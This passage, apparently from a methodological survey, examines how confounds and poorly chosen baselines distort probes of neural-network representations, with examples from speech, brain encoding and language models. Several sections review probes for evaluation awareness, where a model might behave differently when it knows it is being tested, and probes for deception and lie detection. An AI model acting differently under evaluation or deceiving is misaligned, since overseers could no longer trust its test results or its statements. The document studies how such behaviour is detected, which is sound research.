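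The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because fastText vectors are an imperfect substitute for word identity. A linear classifier on these vectors predicted the part of speech with only 62.8% accuracy, while guessing each word's most frequent tag gets about 92%, though the two figures come from different texts and tag sets. Much of what the tag adds to the fastText vector could therefore be information that the word itself would provide, so one-hot word identity would be a stricter baseline.

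The syntax features also include the word's position in the sentence, and BERT adds a position vector to every input. Part of the syntactic contribution in BERT may therefore come from position rather than grammar. Testing part of speech separately from position would show whether it does.

### Unique and shared variance

Removing one set of features at a time measures only what that set explains by itself. If the target and the baseline can both explain some of the variance, the regression doesn't need both, so removing either one costs nothing. Variance partitioning measures this overlap as well. For two sets of features, A and B, de Heer, Huth and colleagues (2017), in *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing*, define the parts as

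unique to A = R²(A, B) − R²(B)

unique to B = R²(A, B) − R²(A)

shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A, B)

The three parts add up to R²(A, B). When A is the target and the response is the representation, the unique part of A is the target's contribution. With a third set, C, the researcher fits seven regressions, one for each combination, and gets seven parts. For example, the variance unique to A is R²(A, B, C) − R²(B, C), and the variance shared by all three is

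R²(A) + R²(B) + R²(C) − R²(A, B) − R²(A, C) − R²(B, C) + R²(A, B, C)

de Heer and colleagues used the three-way version to predict brain activity in seven people who listened to more than two hours of stories in a scanner. Their features described the sound's frequencies, the mouth movements that produce each speech sound, and the meanings of words. In the auditory cortex, each set explained a similar amount of variance, but frequencies and meaning overlapped little. Most of what mouth movements explained, frequencies or meaning could explain too.

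Many newer studies use a network's activations as a predictor of brain activity. The unique part of the activations is then a conditional gain with brain activity as the target. Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, used this approach to find out why speech models predict brain activity so well. The recordings came from 1,268 electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who listened to a 30-minute podcast excerpt. The predictors were activations from three speech models (Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM) and six sets of simpler features, covering acoustics, speech sounds, syntax and meaning. They penalised each set separately in the regression.

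The simpler features shared more than 95% of the variance that the speech models explained in the earliest layers, and more than 75% in the latest layers. The part unique to the speech models grew with depth and model size.

Shimizu and colleagues also tested whether the speech models captured meaning. Their semantic features were GPT-4's answers to 56 yes-or-no questions about each word, alone and in context. In part of Broca's area, a language region, the speech models accounted for about 40% of the variance that the semantic features explained beyond all the non-semantic features.

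These percentages are shares of a small total. Averaged over all electrodes, the correlation between actual activity and the speech models' predictions was about 0.07, although it reached about 0.7 at the best electrodes. Most electrodes were outside the areas that respond to speech. Shared variance doesn't show that a speech model computes the simpler features, as Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge. Crediting all the shared variance to the simpler features is a cautious choice when those features represent a confound.

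An encoding probe on the language model GPT-2 also provides a check on the method. GPT-2 was trained only on text, so acoustic features were expected to explain no unique variance in its activations, and they explained no significant amount. Phonetic, syntactic and semantic features each explained unique variance.

*Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) predicted brain activity from scores for how much each word in a story contributed to a language model's next-word predictions. The scores predicted activity best in the primary auditory cortex, at about 60% of the estimated maximum. This suggested a confound, because the region processes sound and the scores might only have reflected the rhythm of the speech. Rahimi and colleagues therefore fitted a baseline of acoustic features and word rate, and the scores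 still explained some variance that the baseline did not.

### Negative shared variance

The shared part is negative whenever two sets of features explain more together than the sum of what they explain separately. Researchers often draw the parts as overlapping circles, which cannot show a negative shared part.

The shared part can be negative, as the noun and verb example shows. R could be +1 for an ambiguous word used as a noun, −1 for one used as a verb, and 0 for every unambiguous word. Word identity alone explains none of the variance in R, because the average of R is 0 for every word. The tag alone explains 20%. Together they explain all of it, since the word determines whether R is 0 and the tag determines its sign when it isn't. The tag's unique part is therefore 1.00, word identity's is 0.80, and the shared part is 0.20 + 0 − 1.00 = −0.80.

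Negative parts can also come from limited data. In De Heer and colleagues' study, a joint regression sometimes predicted new data worse than a regression on only some of its feature sets, which makes a unique part negative. This happened most often when they combined the large semantic set with one of the smaller sets. They attributed it to overfitting and sampling noise, and corrected it by making the smallest changes to the R-squared values that left no part below zero.

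This correction made the estimates more accurate in simulations, but it assumes that every negative part is an error. The noun and verb example has no sampling error, yet a two-set version of the correction would lower the joint R-squared from 1.00 to 0.73 and raise word identity's from 0 to 0.27, and so reduce the tag's unique part from 1.00 to 0.47. It is better to report a negative shared part and check whether it persists with more data than to correct it automatically.

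### Rich features and linear maps

A larger or more detailed set of features usually explains more variance in the activations. Ivanova and colleagues give the extreme example of a feature set that lists every letter in a sentence. This set would almost certainly predict activations better than syntactic labels do, but it would reveal little about the representation.

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of dimensionality by compressing the 100-dimensional fastText vectors. With 25 dimensions, the lexicon kept about 57% of its contribution to wav2vec2, and with 10 it kept about 29%. They conclude that much of the contribution reflects dimensionality and put more trust in comparisons of the same features across models.

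However, compression removes lexical information as well as dimensions. In another control, the researchers shuffled a set of features across examples, which keeps the dimensions but destroys the information. The results were nearly the same as when they removed the set, so extra dimensions seem to matter mainly because of the information they hold. Either way, the lexicon's lead over syntax depends partly on how much detail the researchers gave each set.

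Another limitation is that a linear encoding probe can attribute variance to the target that the baseline explains nonlinearly. In the earlier example, where B holds two coin tosses and R records whether they differ, a linear regression on the tosses explains none of the variance in R, but one that also includes the target explains all of it.

In *Mind the Gap*, Han, Cho and colleagues (2025) give some evidence on how much nonlinearity matters in practice. They used the activations of a language model and a speech model to predict brain scans of three people listening to podcasts. Their nonlinear model explained 4.29% of the variance, 17% more than a linear regression on the language model alone (3.66%). But most of that improvement came from adding the speech model, since a linear regression on both models reached 4.10%. When the nonlinear model predicted every location in the brain directly,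 instead of a compressed version of the scan, it explained 3.83%, less than the linear regression on both models.

Shen and colleagues reply that their method works with any regression, and that they chose a linear one because it is easier to interpret and standard in probing. That is a fair defence of the method, but its results, like those of conditional probing, still need to be checked against a more flexible regression on the baseline.

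### Important signals with little variance

A network can rely on information that explains little of the variance in its activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from an earlier paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). A small network was trained to output two features of its input, one easy (a linear function) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function), and it output both correctly on every test example. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the task required both equally.

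An ordinary linear probe on that layer could recover both features perfectly, since the network's output layer does so, but an encoding probe would score the easy feature about ten times higher. Houghton and colleagues found that in real language models, too, the general difference between nouns and verbs explains very little of the variation between tokens.

Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature before the easy one. Another part came from the way networks compute nonlinear functions, which can spread a feature over several intermediate signals. Including those signals as predictors explained more of the variance that the hard feature had produced. Lampinen and colleagues accept that such differences may reflect real differences in computation, so "bias" may not be the right word for them. But they warn against treating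 explained variance as a measure of importance.

Shen and colleagues present the encoding probe as a complement to ordinary probes and say that it can't show what the network uses. Rescaling the activations so that every direction has equal variance would remove the encoding probe's bias toward strong signals, but it would also remove most of the reason to reverse the regression. For a single numerical target, the encoding probe's R-squared would then equal the ordinary probe's R-squared divided by the number of directions.

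## Breaking the correlation in the data

Instead of adjusting for a correlation between the target and the confound, a researcher can choose or write examples that don't have it. Suppose B contains the whole confound and is independent of Y in these examples. Then I(B;Y) = 0, and the chain rule gives

I(R;Y|B) = I(R;Y) + I(B;Y|R)

The last term can't be negative, so an ordinary probe that reliably beats chance shows that the representation adds something beyond the confound. Removing the confound from the representation gives the same guarantee, but only if the removal is complete. When the correlation is broken in the data, R can contain any amount of the confound in any form, because no function of B predicts Y, so the researcher doesn't need a regression that describes how the confound affects the activations.

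Snoek and colleagues call a design counterbalanced when the confound and the target are independent. They note that researchers often check only that the two aren't significantly correlated, which doesn't guarantee independence. Counterbalancing in advance is hard in brain research, where nobody knows a participant's brain size until after the scan. It is easier with language models, because an experimenter can rewrite a prompt and run the model again.

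Sometimes only new data can separate a confound from the property being probed. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen3-14B for three types of reasoning, taking the examples of each type from a different benchmark. When they regressed out the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, the probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. This doesn't establish their conclusion that the separation came entirely from format, because each benchmark coincides exactly with one type of reasoning. Regressing out the benchmark therefore equalises the classes' means and defeats a linear probe whatever the activations encode. To tell whether the probe detected format or reasoning, they would need examples of the same type of reasoning in several formats.

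### Matched pairs

A matched pair consists of two inputs that differ only in the property of interest. Linguists call such pairs of sentences minimal pairs. BLiMP, a grammaticality benchmark described in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026), contains 67,000 of them. Anything the two inputs share is equally common in both classes, so matched pairs control even for shared features that nobody has measured, which a measured baseline can't do.

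Pairs also reduce noise. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) looked for intermediate values that a model might hold on the way to an answer. In a Qwen model, the best ordinary probe scored 0.19 with up to 5,249 different questions, while minimal pairs scored 0.91. In Qwen2.5-7B, with up to 45,249 questions, the scores were 0.52 and 0.86. Differences between questions can hide a small signal, so a low score from an ordinary probe is weak evidence that the information is absent.

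Both members of a pair have to go on the same side of the train-test split. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a random split gave an accuracy of 0.244 at one layer, far below chance, because many test examples had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training data. Keeping pairs together raised the accuracy to 0.56.

Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017) give an extreme example from brain decoding in *The Same Analysis Approach*. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in two runs and B in the other two. Suppose the measurement is 10 in every first trial and 20 in every second trial, whatever the condition. Both conditions then average 15, so a t-test shows no difference.

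Holding out a run in which A came first leaves values of 10, 20 and 20 for A and 20, 10 and 10 for B, so a classifier learns that A is higher. In the held-out run A is 10 and B is 20, so it gets both wrong. The same happens whichever run is held out, so accuracy is 0%. Holding out one run of each order at the same time would leave both averages at 15, and the classifier would be back to guessing.

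Görgen and colleagues recommend running the full analysis on only the design variables, such as trial order. For a probing experiment, this means fitting the baseline probe on the same splits even when the design should have made it useless.

### Crossing format and context

Matched pairs hold the confound fixed, while a crossed design varies it independently of the target, so that every value of one occurs with every value of the other. This matters in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. If a model behaves differently when tested, its test results may not predict how it behaves in use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) built probes by subtracting the average activations in deployment contexts from those in testing contexts. The paper compared these probes with random directions and with classifiers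 based on prompt length or special tokens. But benchmark questions also tend to have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, while ordinary requests are free-form.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed context with format. The standard probe learned from benchmark questions and casual user requests of similar length. The paired probe learned from all four combinations and was scored on held-out examples of each. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

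| Prompts | Context | Format | Standard training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| First turns of test dialogues | Evaluation | Casual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | Casual | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe's classifications follow format almost perfectly. It misclassified 94.5% of the user requests that the language model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten as benchmark questions. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on its classifications, so the probe responds to the template rather than the style.

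The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because a probe could classify all four groups correctly by recognising their sources. All the deployment prompts, rewritten or not, come from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations, while the evaluation prompts come from three benchmarks and a dialogue dataset called MuTual. The probe seems especially likely to rely on the source for MuTual prompts, since the first line of a dialogue need not contain any sign of a test. Devbunova describes these prompts as an approximation.

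The rewriting may also have introduced a cue. Only deployment prompts went through DeepSeek-V3, so any trace of its style would identify a benchmark-format prompt as deployment. Devbunova did find one artefact, which was that some rewrites contained answers. The standard probe classified only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before she removed these, and 94 to 95% afterwards.

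The paired probe classified all 920 harmful requests in two other test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, as deployment. Real users could send the same requests, so this isn't clearly a mistake, but it doesn't support the idea that the probe detects evaluation in general. Crossing format with context exposed the standard probe's weakness but didn't establish what the paired probe had learned.

### Crossed wordings and a direction without content

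*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) controlled the tasks more tightly by using identical task text throughout. Noël wrote six introductions that present a task as an evaluation and six that present it as ordinary use. Pairing each evaluation introduction with each ordinary-use introduction gives 36 directions in activation space, each the difference between the average activations under the two introductions.

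If these directions represented evaluation itself, they should be similar even when built from different introductions. Directions built from different introductions had an average cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means identical. Two directions built from the same introductions but different halves of the tasks had a similarity of 0.9995.

The choice of introductions also changed the apparent effect of model size. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated 400 test prompts labelled as testing or deployment. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the introductions. Changing only the deployment introduction could move the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Four models are few for a correlation, but the slopes were fairly stable when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test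 prompts.

Identical task text rules out differences between tasks, but the introductions still differ in ways other than whether they describe a test. One deployment introduction describes a private chat, and another an agent halfway through a job. Deception probes have a similar problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 of them and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%.

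Noël then asked how well a direction with no information about evaluation would score. Noël started with 204 questions that Manek (2026) had used to build a direction. Each question appears twice with different answer letters, and the published direction is the average difference between the two versions. Noël randomly reversed the sign of each question's difference before averaging, which removes any consistent relation to evaluation but keeps the rest of the procedure.

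Noël tested this on four models, each with two prompt formats. The content-free directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores, exceeding them in two of the eight cases. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190 and the content-free scores were 0.220 and 0.203.

This is partly because the score is the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5, above or below, at any layer, so even a random direction scores above zero. The test prompts also contribute, because those labelled as testing are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while those labelled as deployment are real user requests. A classifier trained on word counts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, so a direction only has to correlate with format to score well.

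Matching the prompts used to build a probe is therefore not enough if the test prompts are still confounded. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs with the same task and similar style, length and topic. But it evaluated the direction on datasets that include user chats and school mathematics problems, which differ in much more than whether they are tests. Noël's result shows that these scores are poor evidence that models have a representation of being tested. It doesn't show that they lack one.

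### Comparing examples within a stratum

When researchers can't rewrite the examples, they can compare those that already share the same value of the confound. Each such group is a stratum. Houghton and colleagues did this by training a separate noun–verb probe for each word. Conditional mutual information is the average of the information within each stratum, weighted by how common the stratum is:

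I(R;Y|B) = Σ p(b) I(R;Y|B = b)

A score on selected or designed data doesn't measure the gain in ordinary text. In the invented language of nouns and verbs, the conditional information is 0.2 bits, but an experimenter who tested only ambiguous words would correctly measure 1 bit.

AUROC has a similar decomposition, which *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) applies to probes that predict whether an attempt at a problem will succeed:

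pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within strata) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between strata)

Here each problem is a stratum, and λ is the share of success–failure pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. A predictor that depends only on the problem gives every attempt at that problem the same score, so its AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. With one attempt per problem, λ is zero and the pooled AUROC compares only attempts at different problems.

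Even with several attempts, λ can be tiny. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of the pairs compared attempts at different questions, and one measure of a model's certainty had an AUROC of 0.799 pooled but only 0.583 within questions. The gap was even larger in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), where a predictor that used only each task's failure rate had an AUROC of 0.945 pooled and, necessarily, 0.500 within tasks. Predictors that used the agent's actions scored 0.732 to 0.752 pooled, but 0.498 to 0.542 within tasks.

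Broad strata control less of the confound. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compared a probe for errors in mathematics answers with the verdicts of a language model judge. The probe had the higher AUROC at all five difficulty levels for all three models, by 0.021 to 0.188. But questions at the same level still vary in difficulty, and the levels are the dataset's own labels, which may not match how hard the questions are for each model. Comparing two answers to the same question removes this variation but leaves differences in wording. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a classifier using only the words did as well as a probe.

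### Cues that point the wrong way

If the confound is independent of the target in the test data, a probe that relies on the confound scores at chance, as does a probe that has learned nothing. Reversing the correlation instead distinguishes the two probes, because the one that relies on the confound then scores below chance.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used misleading wording in this way. Their probes predict whether a user's request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, such as a booking. They trained the probes on 1,600 requests, then tested them on 920 ordinary requests and 220 with a misleading cue. One misleading request asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the request itself gives the number.

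The table shows how often each method got all three labels right. Random guessing would get 12.5%.

| Method | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four language models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Bag of words (single words and word pairs) | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word and character n-grams | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes' lead over the best baseline grew from 7–9 percentage points to 20–24, so they don't depend only on the cues these baselines use. But their accuracy fell by about a third, which suggests they use some of the same cues.

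The baselines also show how fully the wording reversed the correlation. On requests with misleading cues about processing, the bag-of-words classifier got that label right 44% of the time, compared with 67% for the Llama probe and 56% for sentence embeddings. On requests with misleading cues about changing something, it still got 79% right, so other words probably indicated the correct label. The selection of requests may also have favoured the probes, because Choo and colleagues used another language model to label the candidates and screen out unclear ones, leaving requests that language models tend to understand.

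Lie detectors show a more complete reversal. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses questions whose true answer disobeys an instruction and whose false answer obeys it. For example, one prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the choices are "(13)" and "[11]". On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they usually scored the false answer as more truthful than the true one.

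Matched training pairs may have caused part of this problem. Two of the probes trained on true facts, each shown once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest or untruthful. Both conditions used the same facts, so their content couldn't predict the label. But a true statement obeys the first instruction and disobeys the second, so the honesty label coincided exactly with obedience. These probes scored 0.07 and 0.17 on the bracket test.

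von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe partly on questions where the instruction demands a false answer. It scored 1.00 on the bracket test and on two others, which reversed the link between truth and how likely the answer was, and between truth and what an assigned character believed. They had designed the training data to break such links, so this isn't surprising. A better test placed true and false answers after the same instruction to play a character such as a flat-earther, and there the new probe scored 0.976. However, on Gemma 4 31B, one of the earlier probes was nearly perfect on all three reversal tests and scored only 0.171 with the characters. Passing tests for known confounds doesn't rule out others.

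### How much to balance

An experimental design controls only for what the experimenter varies or holds fixed. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) tested whether simple features of the sound could explain why a model's activations predicted emotion. The study equalised the loudness of every recording and ran the model again, which controls for loudness however the model encodes it. It still had to use regression to control for other acoustic features.

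Discarding examples to balance the data is riskier than writing new ones, since it can leave an unusually easy sample, as Snoek and colleagues found with brain scans. Balancing a few features can also leave their combinations predictive. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give an example with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment, but a classifier can memorise the four word pairs without learning what "not" means.

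Balancing the word pairs as well would remove that shortcut, but it would also remove the only evidence of how negation works. Schwartz and Stanovsky point out that if a dataset balances every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, nothing is left to learn. Researchers therefore have to decide which features belong to the confound and which to the target, both when they balance the data and when they choose a baseline.

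## Which baseline to use, and when it leaks the target

The choice of baseline determines what a gain can mean, because the baseline represents what the researcher treats as already known. A probe that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly might do better than a baseline that uses the question's length, but not one that uses a rating of its difficulty. Or it might do better than both, but not better than a classifier given the whole question. Researchers who disagree about which baseline is fair mostly disagree about how it relates to the target and the representation.

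### Confounders, mediators and common effects

Causal diagrams make these relations explicit. With an arrow from each cause to its effect, a baseline B can have three positions relative to a target Y and a representation R:

confounder: Y ← B → R

mediator: Y → B → R, or R → B → Y

common effect: Y → B ← R

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) uses such diagrams to classify the variables a researcher might add to a regression that estimates the effect of one variable on another. Adding a confounder removes bias, adding a mediator blocks part of the effect, and adding a common effect can create an association where there was none. A conditional gain measures prediction correctly in all three cases. It doesn't estimate a causal effect, and what it is evidence of depends on the diagram.

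Question difficulty is a typical confounder, because a hard question makes a correct answer less likely and the question also shapes the activations. To test whether the activations reflect how a particular attempt is going, researchers have to control for difficulty.

Word counts are often a mediator, because a user's age affects the words the user writes and the model receives only those words. Garg found that word counts predict age about as well as published probes on Llama-2-Chat do. The model may still have inferred the user's age, since it would have had to do so from the words. The rule against controlling for mediators applies when the researcher wants the total effect, but a probing researcher may want only the part that simple cues don't explain. Word counts are therefore a bad control for testing whether the model has inferred the user's age, but a good one for testing whether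 it does more than add up cues.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates a common effect with an example in which either of two unrelated diseases is enough to put someone in hospital. The diseases are negatively correlated among hospital patients, because a patient without one is more likely to have the other.

The same thing can happen in probing. Suppose a model can only guess at some yes-or-no questions. The target is the true answer, and the representation records the answer the model is about to give, so it contains no information about the target. Once the baseline includes whether the model was right, the representation determines the true answer, and the gain is a full bit. A researcher who keeps only the questions the model answered correctly gets the same spurious gain without adding anything to the baseline.

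A variable can be a common effect even if it is fixed before the model runs. Suppose annotators rate a question as harder when its wording is complicated or the fact it asks about is obscure. Only obscurity affects whether the model is right, and the activations reflect only the wording. Among questions with the same rating, those with complicated wording tend to ask about better-known facts, so the wording predicts whether the model is right, and the activations seem to add information beyond the rating. Cinelli and colleagues use the general form of this case to warn against assuming that any variable measured early is a good control.

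### A baseline that is too weak

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's first attempt at a programming task will pass, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. The study also residualised all 2,560 activations on prompt length. Both controls account for difficulty only to the extent that it varies with length, and two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

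Difficulty alone can produce a score this high. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* predicted success on 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with an AUROC of 0.873, using a measure of each problem's difficulty and ignoring the reasoning. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that difficulty explains the code result, but a prompt-length baseline can't rule out that explanation.

A probe on the prompt can, in one sense, measure only difficulty. The prompt's activations are the same for every attempt at a task, so the probe can't tell a successful attempt from a failed one. For a system that sends hard tasks to a larger model, difficulty is the target, because the system has to estimate how likely the smaller model is to fail. Difficulty becomes a confound when the claim is about the attempt. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* reconstructed a published probe that predicts success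 from the start of a model's reasoning. After four tokens, the reconstruction had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem.

### A baseline that contains the target

A target leak has the opposite effect. If the baseline contains the label in some form, it leaves nothing for the representation to add, so the gain disappears regardless of what the representation encodes.

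*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, by Vladimir Kazei, includes an obvious case of a baseline that leaks the target. The study uses 784 questions in three categories: well-known facts, obscure facts from before the models' training cutoff, and facts from after it. One probe predicts whether a question is about something after the cutoff. The richest baseline includes the category, which gives away the answer, so it scores 100%. The hidden states score 98.2% and would appear to add nothing. Kazei excludes the category for this target, and the hidden states then beat the best remaining baseline by 3 percentage points.

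A less obvious leak comes from a natural measure of difficulty, the model's success rate on a problem excluding the attempt whose outcome the probe has to predict. If the model succeeds in six of ten attempts, the rate over the other nine is 5/9 for each successful attempt and 6/9 for each failed one. Within a problem, the measure therefore ranks every failure above every success, giving an AUROC of 0. If the baseline also identifies the problem, a flexible probe can recover the label perfectly.

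A good check for leakage is whether changing one example's label would change any value in the baseline. It would for both the category and the leave-one-out success rate, so both fail. A variable that passes can still predict the target very well, as the year mentioned in a question does for Kazei's cutoff target. Such a variable is a strong confound and belongs in the baseline.

### A baseline equal to the whole input

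The most demanding baseline is everything the network received, X. By the data-processing inequality, the activations of a deterministic network can't add any information to it:

I(R;Y|X) = 0

This holds for every target and every network, trained or untrained. It also holds while a model is generating its answer, if X includes the tokens generated so far. Activations therefore cannot meet a requirement that they contain information absent from the text.

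The same reasoning makes the ideal baseline unattainable. When a model always picks its most probable next token, the question determines the answer and therefore whether it is correct. A baseline that used all the information in the question would predict correctness without error, but it would have to do the equivalent of running the model.

The experiment can measure only usable information. It compares what a probe can extract from the activations with what a particular reader can extract from the text, so the result depends on the reader's size and training. A positive gain means that the activations present the information in a form the probe can use more easily.

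### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Jan Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* ran into most of these problems in turn. It studies Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. In the main task, a synthetic logic test, the model is given some facts and rules and asked whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers to every question and trained linear probes to predict which would be correct.

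The first version of the experiment read the hidden states up to the line on which the model gives its final answer. A baseline of length and token confidence (the log-probability of the tokens the model chose) had an AUROC of 0.652, and the hidden states raised it to 0.763. But in an audit of 1,557 answers, 56% had stated the correct conclusion before the final-answer line. The gain could therefore have come from conclusions the model had already written, which the baseline doesn't control for.

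The version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had a different flaw. To keep the answer out of the text, Kirin cut each solution off at the final-answer marker, or earlier if the reference number had already appeared. The reference number also determines the label, so the cutoff depended on the label. This could have helped both the probe and the baseline, because three of the baseline's features measured length, so the gain of 0.066 might be too high or too low.

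For a new set of 599 logic questions, Kirin chose the cutoff without using any labels. It used 48 tokens, the longest prefix at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. The test included only responses that had not stated an answer by that point. On these, the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence.

That left difficulty. A second set had 1,164 questions from the two hardest levels, and this time the baseline included six features of the question: prompt length, the number of steps in the proof, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and the correct option. These are the results at 48 tokens:

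| Baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token confidence, first set | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Token confidence, second set | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Also question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| Also the state at the end of the prompt | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

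Six simple features predict correctness as well as the hidden states do, and the gain falls from 0.153 to 0.053. The gains were calculated in slightly different ways, because the combined probe in the first two rows gave the baseline almost no weight. In the last row, the baseline includes the model's state before it wrote anything. The first 48 tokens of reasoning still add about the same amount, so whatever they add was not easy to read from the prompt.

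Including the correct option in the baseline doesn't by itself leak the target, which is whether the model's answer is right, because the correct option doesn't reveal which option the model will choose. Kirin included it because the hidden states at 48 tokens already contain it. However, nobody would have this feature for a new question, and it could inflate the gain from adding hidden states. If the hidden states record which option the model favours, a flexible probe could check whether that option matches the correct one, and the gain would then depend partly on having an answer key. A linear probe can't compute this match from separate records of the two options.

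A text classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens receives the whole input. On the first set, a classifier based on weighted word counts scored 0.641, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.552, and a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a model built for classifying text, scored 0.770. The probe on the hidden states therefore beat the first two by 0.118 and 0.206 but trailed DeBERTa by 0.012. DeBERTa's lead depended on how the responses were labelled. When Kirin labelled each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523 and the probe's reached 0.777.

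Comparing two answers to the same question removes question difficulty as a confound. On the second set, the probe scored the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74% of 73 held-out pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%. So the probe picks up something about the attempt, but that information is also in the text, since the word-count classifier got 75% of the same pairs right and DeBERTa got 72%.

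Much of the probe's signal seems to come from timing. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the incorrect answer committed to an option first. The probe was right in 76% of those pairs and in 52% of the others. If the model makes errors because it commits too early, timing is a mediator between the early hidden states and the error, and adding the time of commitment to the baseline would remove the effect that the probe was detecting.

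The within-question result hasn't carried over to other settings so far. The probe got 53% of pairs right on GSM8K and 57% on a related version of the model, and both intervals include chance.

Kirin also tried a baseline that used the length and confidence of the four finished answers and how many of them agreed. The early probe added nothing measurable to this baseline when deciding which answers to accept. This comparison is right for a system that can wait for four complete answers, but it reveals little about what the early states contain, because the finished answers are effects of those states.

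### What the question alone predicts

Researchers often want to know whether a model can tell which factual questions it will answer correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well a classifier can predict this from the question alone. They encoded each question with sBERT, a text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on the output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

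They identify several shortcuts behind these scores. A model may be good at science and bad at history, so the subject of a question predicts whether the model will answer correctly. A question with two options is easier to guess than an open one. Some datasets list only one of several correct answers, which makes certain kinds of question look harder than they are. In another dataset, the question alone determines the target. It marks questions such as whether you like going to the mountains as unanswerable for every model, so predicting the target requires only reading comprehension.

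Seo and colleagues subtract sBERT's score from the probe's score and attribute the difference to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. This is a separate comparison, and it assumes that the two contributions add up. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the probe scored 0.89 and sBERT 0.83, a difference of 0.06. When the training and test questions came from different domains, the scores fell to 0.70 and 0.58, but the difference rose to 0.13. On Explain, which asks for longer answers, the same change reduced the difference from 0.15 to 0.07.

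The remainder is also narrower than its name suggests. sBERT never receives the model's activations, but its classifier is trained on the model's successes and failures, so it can learn that the model is bad at history. A person who said "I'm bad at history" would be showing some self-knowledge, but the subtraction removes this kind of knowledge and leaves something closer to knowledge about individual questions.

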